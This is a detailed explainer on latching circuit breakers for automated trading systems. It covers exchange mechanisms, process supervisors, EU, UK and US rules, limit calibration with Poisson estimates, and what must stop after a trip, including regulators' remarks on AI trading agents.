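NYSE Arca's 2014 filing shows what can happen when an exchange latches every trip. The exchange's breaker applied to one option class at a time, meaning all the options on one underlying security. A trade counter tracked a firm's activity over a short period, and the firm could set the limit at 1 to 100 trades, 20 to 5,000 contracts, or 100% to 2,000% of its quoted quantity. Market makers had to use the breaker for their quotes, but it was optional for other orders.

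When the breaker tripped, NYSE Arca cancelled the firm's quotes or covered orders in that class and rejected new ones until the firm sent a message asking to re-enter. The exchange wanted this pause to make firms "re-evaluate their positions" before returning. But some requests arrived within two milliseconds of the cancellation. The exchange concluded that programs were sending them, which meant the latch was being reset automatically with almost no cool-off.

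NYSE Arca considered an automated request to resume sufficient, provided the firm did not trip repeatedly in quick succession. It gave little explanation, but the way market makers work suggests a reason. A market maker may have quotes in hundreds of options at once. If the price of the underlying share jumps, other traders can accept many outdated quotes before the firm can change them. The breaker then trips even though the firm's software is working properly. Cancelling the outdated quotes removes the danger, and the firm's program can calculate new prices within milliseconds. Waiting for a person would then keep the firm out of the market for no benefit.

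NYSE Arca thought repeated trips would indicate a real problem, such as a system error. Under its existing rule, a faulty program could trip, ask to re-enter and trip again without anyone looking at it. Some clients had also asked for a change. The exchange therefore added a trigger counter, which counts trips across all option classes. Each firm chooses how many trips to allow, from 1 to 100, within a period of at least 100 milliseconds.

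If the firm exceeds that number, the exchange cancels its quotes or covered orders in every class, including those for which the firm had not turned the breaker on. The firm must then make "non-automated contact" with the exchange before it can return. Otherwise, the trigger counter resets to zero when the period ends or when the firm changes its limits during the day, so a program could keep the count from building up by changing the limits after each trip.

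Nasdaq uses a similar arrangement on its GEMX options exchange, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq GEMX, LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2023). When a market maker exceeds a limit in one option class, the exchange removes its quotes in that class. The firm returns by sending a message with a re-entry indicator, which a program could do. A second control, the market-wide speed bump, counts these removals across all classes. In Nasdaq's example, a firm sets a threshold of 25 removals in 20 seconds. If it reaches that threshold with 15 removals in options on one fund and ten in options on Apple shares, the exchange removes all its quotes, and the firm must contact the exchange's operations department to return.

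The same filing introduced an optional limit on contracts traded over the whole day, and a firm's software can lower the count before it reaches the limit. If the firm trades 10 contracts, its software can send the exchange a message to subtract those 10, for example after checking the trade. If the software stops sending these messages, the count rises with each trade until the breaker trips. A healthy system can therefore keep working without interruption, but the limit works only if the software checks each trade, because a program that subtracted every trade automatically would disable it.

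NYSE's current options controls still have the two stages, according to a specification dated August 2025. After a trip in one underlying security, a firm can approve its own return through a web page or by a message from its software. After too many trips across all securities, the firm must e-mail the exchange's trade desk, and a member of staff must approve the request. The firm must then separately approve each security that contributed to the final trip.

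The preset limit for this second stage is 25 trips in a tenth of a second, the lowest count and shortest period a firm can set. It suits a sudden problem in many securities at once but can miss a fault in one security. A faulty program that re-enters and trips again every five milliseconds trips only about 20 times in a tenth of a second, so it can continue indefinitely without latching the breaker. A firm can catch most such faults by lengthening the period, which NYSE allows up to five minutes. At five minutes, even a program that trips every ten seconds would latch the breaker before the period ends.

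The same problem can arise in any two-stage breaker. With a one-minute cool-off, trips are at least a minute apart, so a breaker that latches on the fifth trip within one minute will never latch. It has to count trips over a window longer than four minutes plus the time that four bursts take.

### Programs that restart other programs

The same choice applies to process supervisors, which restart other programs when they crash. On most Linux computers, the supervisor is systemd, which by default allows a service to start five times in ten seconds and then stops restarting it. An administrator can start the service again after the ten seconds have passed, or clear the count and start it sooner. But the stop isn't always a latch, because an administrator can also set up a timer or an incoming connection to start the service later.

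The default also misses slow crashes. If a service fails three seconds after each start, it starts only about four times in ten seconds, so systemd keeps restarting it indefinitely. This may be acceptable if the service does useful work between crashes, but not if it repeats a payment each time it starts.

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, uses layers of supervisors to restart programs that crash. By default, a supervisor allows one restart in five seconds. If its programs crash more often than that, it stops them all and then shuts itself down. The supervisor above it can then restart the whole group, which may clear a fault that restarting one program did not. If the group fails too often, that supervisor shuts down too, and the same process repeats in the next layer up. The application stops if the top supervisor shuts down.

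These layers can multiply the number of restarts. If supervisors in two layers each allow ten restarts, a program that crashes immediately can restart about 100 times before the upper supervisor stops. A designer who wants a person to investigate after ten failures has to count failures across both layers.

Both systemd and Erlang supervisors count crashes rather than actions, so neither would stop the faulty trading program that keeps buying 100 shares without crashing. If another breaker stops a runaway program by shutting it down, they may also treat the shutdown as a crash and restart the program.

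## What the rules require

EU law requires a latching breaker on many trading systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, lists the controls that investment firms need for algorithmic trading. Article 15, on pre-trade controls, requires firms to have "repeated automated execution throttles". After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

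This throttle is a latching breaker, not the rate limiter its name suggests. Article 15(3) sets out the requirement in two sentences and leaves much of the design to the firm.

### Who has to comply

The duty falls on the firm that trades, not on the exchange or the software supplier. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains the scope of this duty in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance that doesn't bind firms.

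In ESMA's view, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides an order's timing, price, size or anything else beyond where to send it. The rules apply even if a trader approves each order before it goes out, and they cover software that splits large orders into smaller ones, as Knight's router did. They don't apply to a program that only points out an opportunity, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

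A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for it, and the contract should let the firm suspend the software without the supplier's consent. A firm also shouldn't rely only on an exchange's controls, so an execution limit like Cboe's wouldn't be enough by itself.

ESMA allows an exception if a firm explains in its annual self-assessment that its strategies involve no preset repeated execution, or that another control already achieves the same purpose. A rate limiter would not serve that purpose well.

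### What the firm counts

Article 15(3) refers first to the number of times a firm has applied a strategy and then to repeated executions, and these numbers can be very different. At Knight, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions. A breaker with a limit of 1,000 would never have tripped if each customer order counted as one application of the strategy, but it would have tripped in less than a second if each execution counted.

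ESMA describes the control as a limit on "repeated execution of an algorithmic trading strategy", which could support either reading. It also expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order to catch loops. That check would have caught Knight's fault no matter how the firm counted executions.

The count also depends on what the firm treats as one strategy. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour. It warns that some firms may group many instruments and exchanges into one strategy while others claim to have thousands. ESMA is concerned with testing and supervision, but the same choice affects the breaker. A firm with 1,000 strategies, each limited to 100 executions, could make 100,000 executions before all of them reached their limits.

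Article 15(3) does not specify the number of executions or the period over which to count them. Suppose a firm sets a limit of 10,000 executions. If it sets no period, a strategy that is working normally and trades 500 times a day would trip the breaker every 20 trading days. If it sets a period of one second, the breaker would be almost useless, because even Knight's 1,480 executions a second would not trip it. Both designs seem to fit the article's wording.

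ESMA's guidance makes such a design harder to defend. ESMA expects firms to set their limits using quantitative data and to document their reasons. Firms should consider the type of trading, the instruments and exchanges involved, market conditions and how much risk they accept. They should also record how often each control trips and use those figures when they review the limits.

### What "disabled" covers

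Article 15(3) of RTS 6 requires the firm to disable "the trading system". RTS 6 elsewhere distinguishes between a trading system, an algorithm and a strategy, so on a literal reading the firm must stop everything on the system when one strategy reaches its limit. A firm that wants to stop only that strategy would be safer running each strategy as a separate system.

ESMA's guidance is less clear on this point. It groups the execution throttle with other "hard blocks", which it describes as mechanisms that stop an individual order, at least temporarily. But a control that rejected one order and then checked the next would leave the system running, which is not what Article 15(3) describes.

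ESMA also recommends writing the limits for hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, so that no order can exceed them. This makes the limits harder for a trader to change but exposes them to faults in the algorithm, like the one that disabled Knight's share counter. A firm that follows this advice could also keep a second count outside the algorithm.

The article doesn't mention orders that are waiting at an exchange. Article 14 separately requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing outstanding orders and positions.

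Article 15(3) also doesn't specify how to store the stopped state. But if a tripped system starts trading again because someone rebooted the computer, no designated person has re-enabled it, so a latch that a reboot clears doesn't meet the requirement.

### Who may re-enable the system

Article 15(3) requires a staff member designated by the firm to re-enable the system, so neither a timer nor a program can do so. Automated re-entry requests like those at NYSE Arca would not count. The article doesn't require the staff member to be independent of the trading desk, find the cause of the trip or record a reason for restarting.

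As written, RTS 6 is stricter about releasing a single blocked order than about restarting a whole trading system, which needs only one person. Under Article 15(6), a firm may submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated individual must authorise it.

ESMA's guidance partly fills this gap. Under the guidance, traders should not be able to override a hard block without a thorough review of its limits, even if someone else agrees. Any change to the limits should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Firms should also have written procedures for what to do after an execution throttle trips, and these should be proportionate to the disruption that could follow.

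None of this clearly prevents a designated trader from restarting a system with its limits unchanged. Raising a limit takes more work, because ESMA lists changes to risk thresholds and kill-switch logic as material changes. Firms must approve material changes and keep a timestamped record of them, and should consider retesting afterward.

### Message limits and the kill functionality

Article 15(1)(d) requires a limit that prevents a firm from sending the exchange an excessive number of messages to submit, change or cancel orders. It doesn't require the firm to disable the system or have anyone re-enable it, so a rate limiter can satisfy this rule, while the execution throttle in Article 15(3) has to latch.

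In the invented case, the execution throttle would eventually stop the program if the exchange executed the orders that passed the message limit, but a throttle that counted only completed trades would never trip if those orders sat unexecuted.

Article 12 requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any exchange. It does not require them to block new orders, as a full kill switch would, so a runaway program could replace the cancelled ones. Article 12 also sets no restart procedure, though Article 14 requires firms to have a policy on using the function.

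To make selective cancellation possible, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

Firms must test these controls every year at twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. A runaway system could produce far more traffic than that, so a breaker that passes the test might still fall behind, as Knight's monitoring tool did.

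### The rule in the EU and the UK today

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA still lists the execution throttle among the five controls it expects firms to have for each instrument. The briefing followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU, prompted by a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Regulators found that most firms had the controls, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

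The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The current text is in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), a chapter in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. Article 15(3) has the same wording as the EU version. When the FCA updated the chapter in October 2025, it changed Article 9, on annual self-assessments, but not Article 15. ESMA wrote its guidance for EU supervisors, so UK firms have less official help with the questions the wording leaves open.

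In August 2025 the FCA published a review of compliance with RTS 6 at ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations but had weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. The review introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* notes that the FCA has since said it will continue to monitor firms' use of algorithms.

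### The United States

Neither of the main US rules on this subject requires a manual restart. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule) applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to customers. These firms must have controls that reject apparent duplicate orders and orders outside suitable price or size limits, whether the limits apply to each order or to orders over a short period.

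In the invented case, a firm could comply by rejecting every repeat of the order for 100 shares, without shutting down the faulty program or having a person restart it. But the controls must be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders, so a firm whose breaker repeatedly restarted a faulty program could still violate the rule. The SEC penalised Knight under this rule even though the rule has no restart requirement. The chief executive must also certify each year that the firm's controls comply.

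The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. Its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) apply to exchanges rather than trading firms. An exchange must adopt rules for its participants that help prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also apply its own risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

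An exchange may decide that it needs a latch to meet these duties, but the principles don't require one. The CFTC argued that detailed rules might not suit every market and could become outdated as technology changed. Most commenters on the proposal agreed, including several exchanges and trade associations. The campaign group Better Markets objected that the principles were too imprecise to enforce. In reply, the CFTC pointed to penalties it had already imposed under other broadly worded principles.

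The principles also focus on harm to the market. The CFTC describes a market disruption as an event that starts with one participant and significantly disrupts the exchange or other participants' ability to trade. A runaway trading system that lost only its owner's money might not count as a disruption, but it could still be a "system anomaly", which the principles also cover.

Some US firms need a person to restart their trading after repeated trips, because options exchanges' own rules require the firm to contact the exchange directly. Each exchange's rules apply only to trading on that exchange, so a faulty program could keep sending orders elsewhere.

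### What regulators have said about trading agents

ESMA notes that RTS 6 doesn't specifically mention AI, but it defines an algorithm broadly enough to include an AI agent that chooses the price, size or timing of an order. If an investment firm uses such an agent to trade, Article 15(3) requires a breaker that only a designated person can reset. ESMA also expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their controls. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

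AI agents make a strategy's trades harder to count because an agent may revise its plan after each trade. If the firm treated every new plan as a new strategy, the count would keep resetting to zero. Counting all of the agent's trades together would avoid this.

UK officials have said more about stopping AI systems than about restarting them. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in the speech *Agents of change* whether something like circuit breakers or kill switches is needed to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden did not discuss how trading would resume. At the time, trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though Breeden warned that this could change quickly.

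Breeden also doubted that people could realistically supervise every action an agent takes. A latching breaker takes much less of their time because the agent can work without approval until a trip. If the agent trips often, though, people would have to spend much of that time restarting it.

In September 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also wanted a kill switch for AI. Two months later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups.

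The FCA has also published guidance on AI agents in financial services. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if someone else supplies it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, in normal operation and under stress. These expectations add to the manual restart that Article 15(3) already requires of UK investment firms.

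**What each rule requires**

| Rule | Trigger | Required stop | Required restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 15(3) (EU and UK) | A preset number of repeated executions | The trading system shuts off automatically | A designated staff member re-enables it |
| RTS 6, Article 15(1)(d) (EU and UK) | Too many messages that submit, change or cancel orders | The firm's controls block the excess messages | None specified |
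| RTS 6, Article 12 (EU and UK) | The firm decides to use it in an emergency | The firm cancels any or all unexecuted orders | None specified |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Orders outside price or size limits, or apparent duplicates | The broker's or dealer's controls reject those orders | None specified |
| CFTC risk principles (US futures exchanges) | Risk of a market disruption or system anomaly | The exchange chooses suitable rules and controls | None specified |

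## Choosing what to count, over what period and at what limit

RTS 6 requires many firms to have a latching breaker but lets them choose the limit and the period. Both choices depend on what the breaker counts, where in the system it counts it, and how busy the system normally gets.

### What to count

In the invented case, counting the orders sent catches the fault whether or not the duplicate orders trade. But a market maker's program may replace hundreds of quotes whenever a share price moves, so its order limit has to be high.

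A count of executions measures trades the firm must pay for. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from FIA, a futures industry trade association, recommends limiting how many times a strategy or identical order can trade and re-enter the market without human intervention. FIA wants the trading firm to set this limit, not its broker or the exchange, because the right number depends on the strategy.

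An execution count misses messages that never lead to a trade. On 14 November 2007, an algorithm at the bank Credit Suisse sent NYSE hundreds of thousands of requests to cancel and replace orders that, because of a programming fault, it had generated but never sent. The requests added to the exchange's message backlog, according to NYSE's account in IEEE Spectrum's *stock exchanges at risk from rogue trading algorithms*. The TRADE's *NYSE raps Credit Suisse over rogue prop desk algo* reports that the exchange was rejecting the messages, and that Credit Suisse didn't know until the exchange told it the next day. A count of executions or new orders would not have included these requests.

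A breaker therefore needs to count cancellations and replacements too, but it shouldn't block cancellations, which reduce a firm's risk. FIA says a message limit should never reject a cancellation. CME Group's *Messaging Controls* describes a compromise, with a limit of 1,000 a second for cancellations and 500 a second for new orders, replacements and some other messages. Messages that fail the exchange's checks count towards the lower limit, so enough invalid requests can reach it.

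Counting only identical actions allows a much lower limit than counting all actions, because a healthy program may rarely send the same order ten times in a second. But a runaway program that follows the market price may change each order by a cent, so no two are identical. Some healthy programs also split a large order into many equal pieces, which could cause a false trip. A looser definition of "identical", such as orders for the same share on the same side (buy or sell), catches more runaways but causes more false trips.

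A breaker can also compare the orders leaving a system with those entering it, a check that Knight's router lacked. Both numbers rise in a busy market, so the ratio stays fairly steady. A market maker's program has no incoming orders, because it responds to prices. Exchanges sometimes judge such programs by their order-to-trade ratio, which compares orders submitted with the quantity traded. FIA notes that this analysis happens after the trading session, and that the ratio may mean little for products that seldom trade.

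| What the breaker counts | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders sent | Duplicate orders, whether or not they trade | Floods of cancellations and replacements |
| Executions | Unwanted trades | Messages that don't lead to trades |
| Cancellations and replacements | Floods of changes to orders | Duplicate new orders |
| Identical actions | Exact repeats, at a low limit | Repeats that differ slightly |
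| Outgoing orders per incoming order | Loops inside the system | Duplicates that arrive from outside |

### Fixed, sliding and cumulative windows

A fixed window counts actions in set periods and resets to zero after each one. Kong, which makes software for managing web traffic, explains in *Rate limiting window types* that each request affects only the window that contains its timestamp.

Fixed windows can miss a burst that straddles two of them. Appwrite's *firewall rate limit strategies* gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute that lets 200 through within a couple of seconds, half at the end of one minute and half at the start of the next. Appwrite considers this unimportant where the limit is only a coarse safety net, for instance against runaway scripts. That is true of a runaway that keeps going, because it will trip the breaker in the second window. But a fault that sends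 one short burst and stops may not trip the breaker. If the breaker trips at 50 orders in a second, such a burst can contain 98 orders, 49 in each window.

CME Group's Mass Quote Protection, a latching breaker for firms that quote prices for options on futures, counts over fixed one-second windows. The count returns to zero at the end of each window if the firm hasn't reached its limit, so a firm can trade nearly twice its limit in the moments around a reset.

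A sliding window always covers the most recent period, so it has no fixed boundary where a burst of orders could be split between two counts. For a limit of 50 orders a second, the breaker stores the times of the last 49 orders. When another order arrives, the breaker trips if the oldest of those times is less than a second ago.

A cumulative count runs all day without resetting. Its limit must exceed a whole day's normal activity, so it reacts slowly to a sudden runaway, but it is useful against slow ones.

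### Strategy, account or firm

Suppose a firm runs 100 strategies that each send about one order a second. It could set a limit of ten orders a second for each strategy, or 200 a second for the whole firm. If one strategy starts sending 20 a second, its breaker trips in about half a second, but the firm's total rises only to about 120 a second, so the firm-wide breaker never trips. If bad price data makes every strategy send three a second, none reaches its limit, but the total of 300 a second trips the firm-wide breaker in under a second.

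A firm therefore needs limits at both levels. An account-level limit between them catches several strategies that together trade too much for one client or desk. The narrower limits also let the firm stop one faulty strategy while the others continue.

A breaker can count activity on a single connection but stop activity on several. CME Group's *Mass Quote Protection Session Linking* (2026) describes a feature, scheduled to start in July 2026, that lets a firm link up to five of its connections to the exchange. A trip on one cancels the firm's quotes on all the linked connections, and each then needs its own reset. But if each connection still has its own count, a program that spreads its quotes across five of them could trade nearly five times the limit before any connection trips.

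### Where to measure

The breaker should count actions at the last point before they leave the system, which in a trading firm is the gateway that sends messages to the exchange. A counter placed earlier misses anything that later parts of the system add, and it may include actions that never happen. For example, a counter of generated orders inside Credit Suisse's algorithm would have included orders that the exchange never received, while a counter of all messages at the gateway would have recorded the flood of replacement requests.

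The gateway should count each order and check the limit in a single step before sending it. Otherwise, two parts of the program can both read a count of 49 and both send an order.

Executions are harder to count in a system with several gateways, because each gateway counts only its own. If each of eight gateways allows 1,000 executions, the system can make 8,000. A central counter can track the total, but only after a delay, and the overshoot is roughly the runaway system's execution rate multiplied by that delay. At Knight's rate of 1,480 executions a second, a central counter that updated once a second could overshoot by about 1,480, which is more than the 1,000-execution limit in the earlier example. A local limit on each gateway would reduce this overshoot.

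A firm can also check its own count of executions against the exchange's. FIA recommends comparing the firm's records with a drop copy, a feed in which the exchange reports the firm's trades almost immediately after they happen.

### Calculating how often a breaker trips falsely

Suppose a program sends an average of 20 orders a second and its breaker trips at the 50th order in a one-second window. If orders arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number in each window follows a Poisson distribution:

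P(exactly k orders) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the mean number of orders per window. With a mean of 20, adding up the probabilities for 50 orders or more gives a chance of about 1 in 80 million per window. A US share-trading day has 23,400 one-second windows, so a false trip would happen about once every 14 years.

This figure is for fixed windows. A sliding window gives random clusters more chances to reach the limit, because it checks the preceding second at every order. By a standard approximation, it would cause a false trip about once every nine months of trading, 18 times as often as fixed windows.

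If a busy market doubles the mean to 40 orders a second, about 7% of fixed windows reach the limit. The breaker then has a 99% chance of tripping within the first minute.

The daily average barely reflects this risk. If the mean doubles for 1% of the day, just under four minutes, the daily average rises only from 20 to 20.2 orders a second, but about 16 windows would reach the limit on a typical day. A latching breaker would stop the program at the first one. If each stop costs $20,000, as in the earlier example of a ten-minute wait, one stop a day costs about $5 million a year.

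Real orders also tend to cluster more than the Poisson model assumes, because one price change can prompt a program to send many at once. A firm should therefore base its limit on the highest counts it has observed over windows of the same length as the breaker's. Its records should include market openings, economic announcements and other very busy periods. ESMA expects firms to review their limits as often as changes in trading require.

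The firm must then check whether it can afford the loss the limit would allow. If each unwanted execution could cost $115, as at Knight, and the firm can afford to lose $10,000, the limit can't be above 86. That limit works if the highest normal count is 65. If the highest normal count is 120, any limit low enough to contain the loss would cause false trips. The firm would then have to count something else, such as identical orders, or give each strategy its own limit.

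ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders on the market during the day and update their controls accordingly. But if a limit rises automatically with recent traffic, a runaway that grows slowly can raise its own limit, so such a limit needs a fixed maximum.

### Fewer false trips

False trips are more disruptive when the breaker latches, so they should be rarer. The simplest way to reduce them is to raise the limit and add a warning level below it. At the normal mean of 20 orders a second, a warning set at 40 would sound about once a day. A breaker that latches at 80 would practically never trip, and even if the mean rose to 40, it would trip in only about 1 of 59 million windows.

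ESMA strongly recommends warnings of this kind, which it calls soft blocks. It suggests that a trader should have to actively dismiss each one, for example by re-entering the order, and that several in a row should alert the staff who monitor trading. A warning helps people prepare for a busy spell or find a slow fault, but it is little use against a fast runaway, which at Knight's speed would go from 40 to 80 in less than 0.03 seconds.

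A longer window also reduces false trips, because random bursts average out. A limit of 500 orders in ten seconds allows the same average rate as 50 in one second, but it trips far less often by chance.

| Limit | Windows with a false trip at a mean of 20 a second | Windows with a false trip at a mean of 40 a second | Orders from a sudden runaway before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in one second | 1 in 80 million | 7% | Up to 50 |
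| 80 in one second | Practically none | 1 in 59 million | Up to 80 |
| 500 in ten seconds | Practically none | 1 in 1.2 million | Up to 500 |

A firm can use the last two limits together. The one-second limit stops a sudden runaway at 80 orders, and the ten-second limit catches a program that keeps sending 55 a second. The ten-second limit would also trip on healthy trading that stays above 50 orders a second for ten seconds, so the firm has to check its past peaks for each window.

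The breaker can also require a second signal before it trips. For example, it could trip at 50 orders a second only if the program had also sent more than three orders for each customer order. FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold* describes a charge that depends on two signals. CME Group may charge a firm $10,000 if it sends more than 10 million messages in a day and more than 500 messages for each contract traded. A firm that sends many messages because it trades a lot doesn't have to pay.

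If the breaker needs two signals to trip, an error in the count of customer orders may keep it from tripping during a real runaway. The breaker should therefore also trip on the order count alone at a higher limit, perhaps 150 orders a second.

### Slow runaways

A frequency trip can't catch a fault that stays below its limit. In the invented case, the breaker trips at ten orders in a second, so it would never trip if the faulty program sent nine a second instead of 20. In a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the program would send 210,600 orders for about 21 million shares. The faster fault would do far less harm because the breaker would stop it after 1,000 shares.

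Raising the limit to avoid false trips makes this problem worse. With a limit of 80 orders a second, a fault that doubled a program's usual rate from 20 to 40 would look like the busy spells the limit allows for. It could send 468,000 extra orders in a day.

A frequency trip therefore needs a cumulative count or a level trip alongside it. If the program in the invented case normally sends no more than 300 orders a day, a daily limit of 500 orders would stop a fault that sends nine duplicates a second in just under a minute. At one duplicate every ten seconds, the same limit would take 83 minutes to stop it, by which time the program could have bought 50,000 shares. A position limit of 20,000 shares would stop it after about 33 minutes.

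A position limit would miss alternating purchases and sales like some of Knight's, because they offset each other. Cboe's (2026) specification for US share trading includes limits on both net and gross value. A limit on net value has the same weakness, since net value is the difference between purchases and sales, but gross value is their sum and rises with every trade.

### Cboe's Risk Monitor Mechanism

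Cboe's latching breaker for options, the Risk Monitor Mechanism, combines most of these choices. A rule filing by Cboe (2026) lists five quantities it can count:

- the number of contracts traded
- the value of those trades
- the number of executions
- the percentage of the firm's outstanding contracts that have traded
- the number of times the other limits have tripped

The percentage adds up across quotes. If a firm has four quotes for 100 contracts each and other traders take 80, 50, 60 and 10 of them, the total is 200%.

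Firms can set each limit for the whole day or for a chosen period as short as a tenth of a second. The limits can cover options on one security, all trading under one firm identifier or, for some counts, a group of identifiers. Cboe gives the example of a firm that accepts $100 of trades in a second but only $5,000 in five minutes, a sixth of what the one-second limit alone would allow. The firm can add a limit on total executions to catch trading too slow to reach either limit.

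Some of the counting rules could surprise a firm. If a firm sets a default limit of ten executions a second for all securities and then adds a contract limit for one security, the default no longer applies to that security, which then has no execution limit. The breaker also ignores trades with the same firm identifier on both sides, so it would miss a faulty program that traded with itself.

Resets can also undermine the cumulative limits. In one of Cboe's examples, a firm has used $25,000 of a $100,000 limit when a different limit trips on the same security. The reset returns every count for that security to zero, so the firm can trade the full $100,000 again. A slow runaway could keep trading without reaching the cumulative limit if people repeatedly reset the breaker after other trips. A firm that wants a true daily total has to keep its own count.

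In April 2026 Cboe gave firms more control over what counts towards the limits on contracts and executions. Firms can now exclude trades made in certain auctions and count only part of each trade with a particular type of counterparty, such as 20% of each trade with a public customer. Cboe argues that the auctions have their own protections, such as requirements to improve the price, and that different counterparties present different risks.

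These options could reduce false trips for a market maker whose main worry is that professional traders will take its outdated quotes. They also make the breaker less sensitive to runaways. If trades with customers count for 20%, a limit of ten executions allows 50 of them, and if they count for nothing, which Cboe permits, the limit never stops them. The new options don't change the limits on value or percentage, so a firm that uses these options should also keep one of those limits.

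Trading can also exceed a limit before the breaker stops it. Cboe checks a limit for one security inside the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, so the engine can cancel the firm's orders as soon as the limit trips. Limits that cover all of a firm's trading need information from several engines. A separate process adds up the trades and sends the engines messages to stop, and Cboe warns that more trades may happen while those messages are in transit. Cboe's share exchanges check all their limits this way. The messages normally arrive in less than a millisecond. In that time, a runaway as fast as Knight's would make one or two more trades.

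Since April 2026, options firms can ask each engine to check the firm-wide limits against its own trades as well. This stops runaway trading on one engine sooner. But if a firm resets the breaker very quickly, the trip may not have reached the other engines yet, and they will stop the firm's trading again when it does.

Even a check inside the engine can overshoot, because Cboe doesn't split a trade to keep it within a limit. If a firm has a limit of ten contracts and a quote for 15, another trader can take 12 before the breaker cancels the rest. Orders that Cboe has passed to other exchanges can also still trade. A firm with a limit of ten executions that has made eight and has three orders elsewhere may end up with 11. A firm should therefore set its limit below the most it can tolerate, leaving room for its largest order, any orders it has at other exchanges, and the trades that a runaway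 system could make before the stop reaches every engine.

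## What must stop and what must keep working after a trip

A latched trading system can stay stopped for hours, so it has to be safe while stopped. Blocking new orders isn't always enough. If the firm holds shares when the breaker trips, it still gains or loses money as their price moves. If it was halfway through a hedge (an offsetting trade meant to cancel that risk), it has only half the protection. Orders already resting at an exchange can also still trade.

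These risks grow with the length of the stop. Upward and downward price changes partly cancel out, so the typical change grows roughly with the square root of time. A share that typically moves $2 in 20 minutes would move about $6 in three hours.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects firms to have controls that stop trading until a person restarts it, and to set out in advance what will happen to outstanding orders. It also expects risk managers to have plans for a malfunction that stops trading and leaves the firm over its risk limits or unable to meet its contracts.

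### Five possible responses

| Response | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify only | Needless stops | Everything, because trading continues | Nobody reacts in time |
| Block new orders, allow cancellations | New unwanted orders | Open positions and resting orders | Prices move before anyone cancels the resting orders |
| Cancel resting orders and block | New unwanted orders and trades at outdated prices | Open positions and unfinished hedges | Some orders survive, or a cancelled order was limiting a loss |
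| Allow only orders that reduce the position | Growth in the position | Any position that nobody reduces | The firm's record of its position is wrong |
| Close everything | Later price moves | The firm's money, if it must sell at poor prices | Few buyers are available, or the closing program is faulty |

NYSE Arca offers the first three for options. According to its May 2026 filing (Federal Register, 2026), a cancel and block leaves in place auction-only orders and orders marked "good till cancelled", which can stay open for days.

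The filing changes how the breaker counts trades by letting firms give them a weight of up to 200%, depending on the type of counterparty. Cboe's weights stop at 100%. At a weight of 200%, the breaker trips after half as many trades as at 100%.

Under either kind of block, NYSE accepts cancellations but rejects changes to existing orders. A firm that wants to halve a resting order therefore has to cancel all of it.

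### Orders that survive a stop

A firm that wants to remove every order after a trip may have to do part of the work itself. NYSE's kill switch has separate commands for ordinary, auction and good-till-cancelled orders. These commands can't remove opening-auction orders after the exchange's cut-off time.

CME Group's *Kill Switch* describes a switch that cancels a firm's day orders and good-till orders but not its mass quotes, the bundles of quotes that market makers send. The switch also does not cancel resting orders when a market is closed or within 30 seconds of opening. It blocks almost all further messages from the firm, but CME Group's *Message Impact* lists an exception for a message that cancels all of the firm's quotes.

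Disconnecting the program may not cancel its orders. According to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*, orders keep working after CME closes a firm's connection unless the firm uses cancel-on-disconnect, a service that cancels them automatically. FIA wants this service to be optional because cancelling orders can also add risk. For example, it might cancel a stop order, which sells a position if the price falls to a set level.

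### A half-finished hedge

Suppose a market maker has bought 500 call options, each giving it the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price. The options gain or lose 50 cents a share when the share price moves by $1, so together they behave like 25,000 shares. To offset them, the firm's program starts selling 25,000 shares short, which means selling shares the firm doesn't own and will have to buy back. The firm's own breaker trips when the program has sold 12,500, so the firm is still exposed as if it owned 12,500 shares.

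The firm also has resting quotes to buy or sell 300 more contracts. Other traders will accept the quote to buy once the share price has fallen by 20 cents, or the quote to sell once it has risen by 20 cents. The breaker stays latched for 20 minutes while the share price falls steadily by $2.

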